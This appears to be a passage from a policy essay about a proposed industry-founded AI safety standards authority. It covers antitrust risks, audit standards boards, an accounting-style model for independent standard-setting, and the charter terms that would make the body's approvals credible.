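American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate joint standards if companies don't use them to exclude rivals unfairly. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its model code. The proposal lost 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the legal protection for lobbying did not cover the leading steel company's conduct. If the founders wrote a test that open models were bound to fail, they could face a similar lawsuit.

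The 2004 law that shields some standards bodies would reduce the risk for ordinary standards work only if the authority adopted the open and balanced procedures the law requires.

An agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend. Hassabis suggested that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough, although this isn't among the authority's reported tasks. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition among members before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. A court might reject a similar safety argument from three AI companies that agreed to delay their models, even if the delay made everyone safer.

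Government supervision also matters for antitrust. Courts have exempted some joint rules in the securities industry from antitrust law because the SEC supervises them, and the planned authority would have no such supervisor. The founders could still ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan, and publish the reply. If they don't, cautious lawyers might stop them from sharing information that would prevent accidents.

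### Audit standards boards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2025) argues that publishing more audit standards can do harm, because the standards contradict one another and go out of date. It proposes a permanent board that would develop and keep revising methods for auditing AI. Its examples come from accounting, medicines, aviation and nuclear power, where standards depend on institutions that maintain them. The audits would cover the whole process of developing an AI system, including ethical questions, and would involve people outside the industry.

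This scope is an advantage over testing models shortly before release. The AI Security Institute reports that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A model that a company uses internally for months could cause harm before any release test begins. An auditor who examines the whole process could ask who had access to the model and what they did about warning signs.

A board devoted to audit standards would also not need to test models itself, so it wouldn't be judging its own work. But it would need money, and developers would need a reason to submit to audits under its standards. Without a law or pressure from large customers, the developers with the most to hide could refuse.

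### An independent standard-setter modelled on accounting

The law professor Stavros Gadinis offers a more detailed plan for independence in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He starts from a Supreme Court ruling in June that left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. An AI regulator would therefore be only as independent as the president allowed. He thinks AI companies already have many of the right internal procedures, but nobody independent checks whether they follow them. His plan would add a written standard and auditors who inspect companies against it.

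International accounting provides a model for such a body. Professional bodies founded a standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it themselves for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the founders separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and received salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

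Gadinis's design directly addresses the planned authority's main weakness, which is that the companies facing the rules would also pay the people who write them. But accounting standards also owe much of their influence to legal compulsion, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts and so can't ignore the standards. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, and replaced voluntary contributions to the American accounting standards board with compulsory fees. The international board's independence also has limits. In October 2008, under pressure from the EU, it relaxed a rule on valuing financial assets without its usual consultation.

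Accounting also had centuries of practice to draw on, while the Council on Foreign Relations finds no settled science for assessing frontier models. An auditor can check that a developer ran the tests it promised, but may not know whether those were the right tests.

Gadinis's proposal is better for deciding who should control the standards, the audit board is better for deciding what the auditors should examine, and a single organisation could combine them. The accounting history suggests that the planned authority could start as a club and become independent later, if somebody made recognition conditional on independence. The accountants took 28 years to make that change, but Illinois needs credible auditing standards by 2028 and could insist on independence from the start.

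### Charter terms that would change the verdict

On present evidence, the authority would be a self-constituted body with a great deal of expertise and no independent check. A regulator or buyer could use its test methods if outsiders had reproduced the results, but shouldn't treat its approval of a founder's model as independent assurance. The following terms would justify more trust:

- **Board:** Most members have no job, shares or consulting contract with an AI developer, and the founders can't dismiss them.
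- **Money:** Members pay several years' fees in advance according to their revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and use only non-industry money for deciding what counts as "safe", with companies paying for shared testing equipment.
- **Procedure:** The authority publishes drafts and replies to comments, and lets non-members appeal.
- **Access:** Testers have a contractual right to examine models, including before heavy internal use, and can publish failures without the developer's consent.
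- **Threshold:** Independent experts decide which models count as frontier models and publish their reasons.
- **Penalties:** A member that releases a model after it fails pays a fixed sum, even if it then leaves.
- **Oversight:** The authority must accept public supervision if a legislature provides for it.

The terms on the board, money and access matter most for credibility. If all three were in place, a pass from the authority would be useful evidence about a model even if no law recognised it. Without guaranteed access, even an independent board could judge only what the companies chose to show it.

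A good charter wouldn't be enough to make the body legitimate, because the founders can't give themselves the right to set acceptable risks for everyone else. The promise to accept public supervision would help, and so would leaving those decisions to legislatures until that supervision begins. It also matters who can amend the charter, because if the three founders can do so by themselves, they can remove any of these protections when it starts to cost them money.
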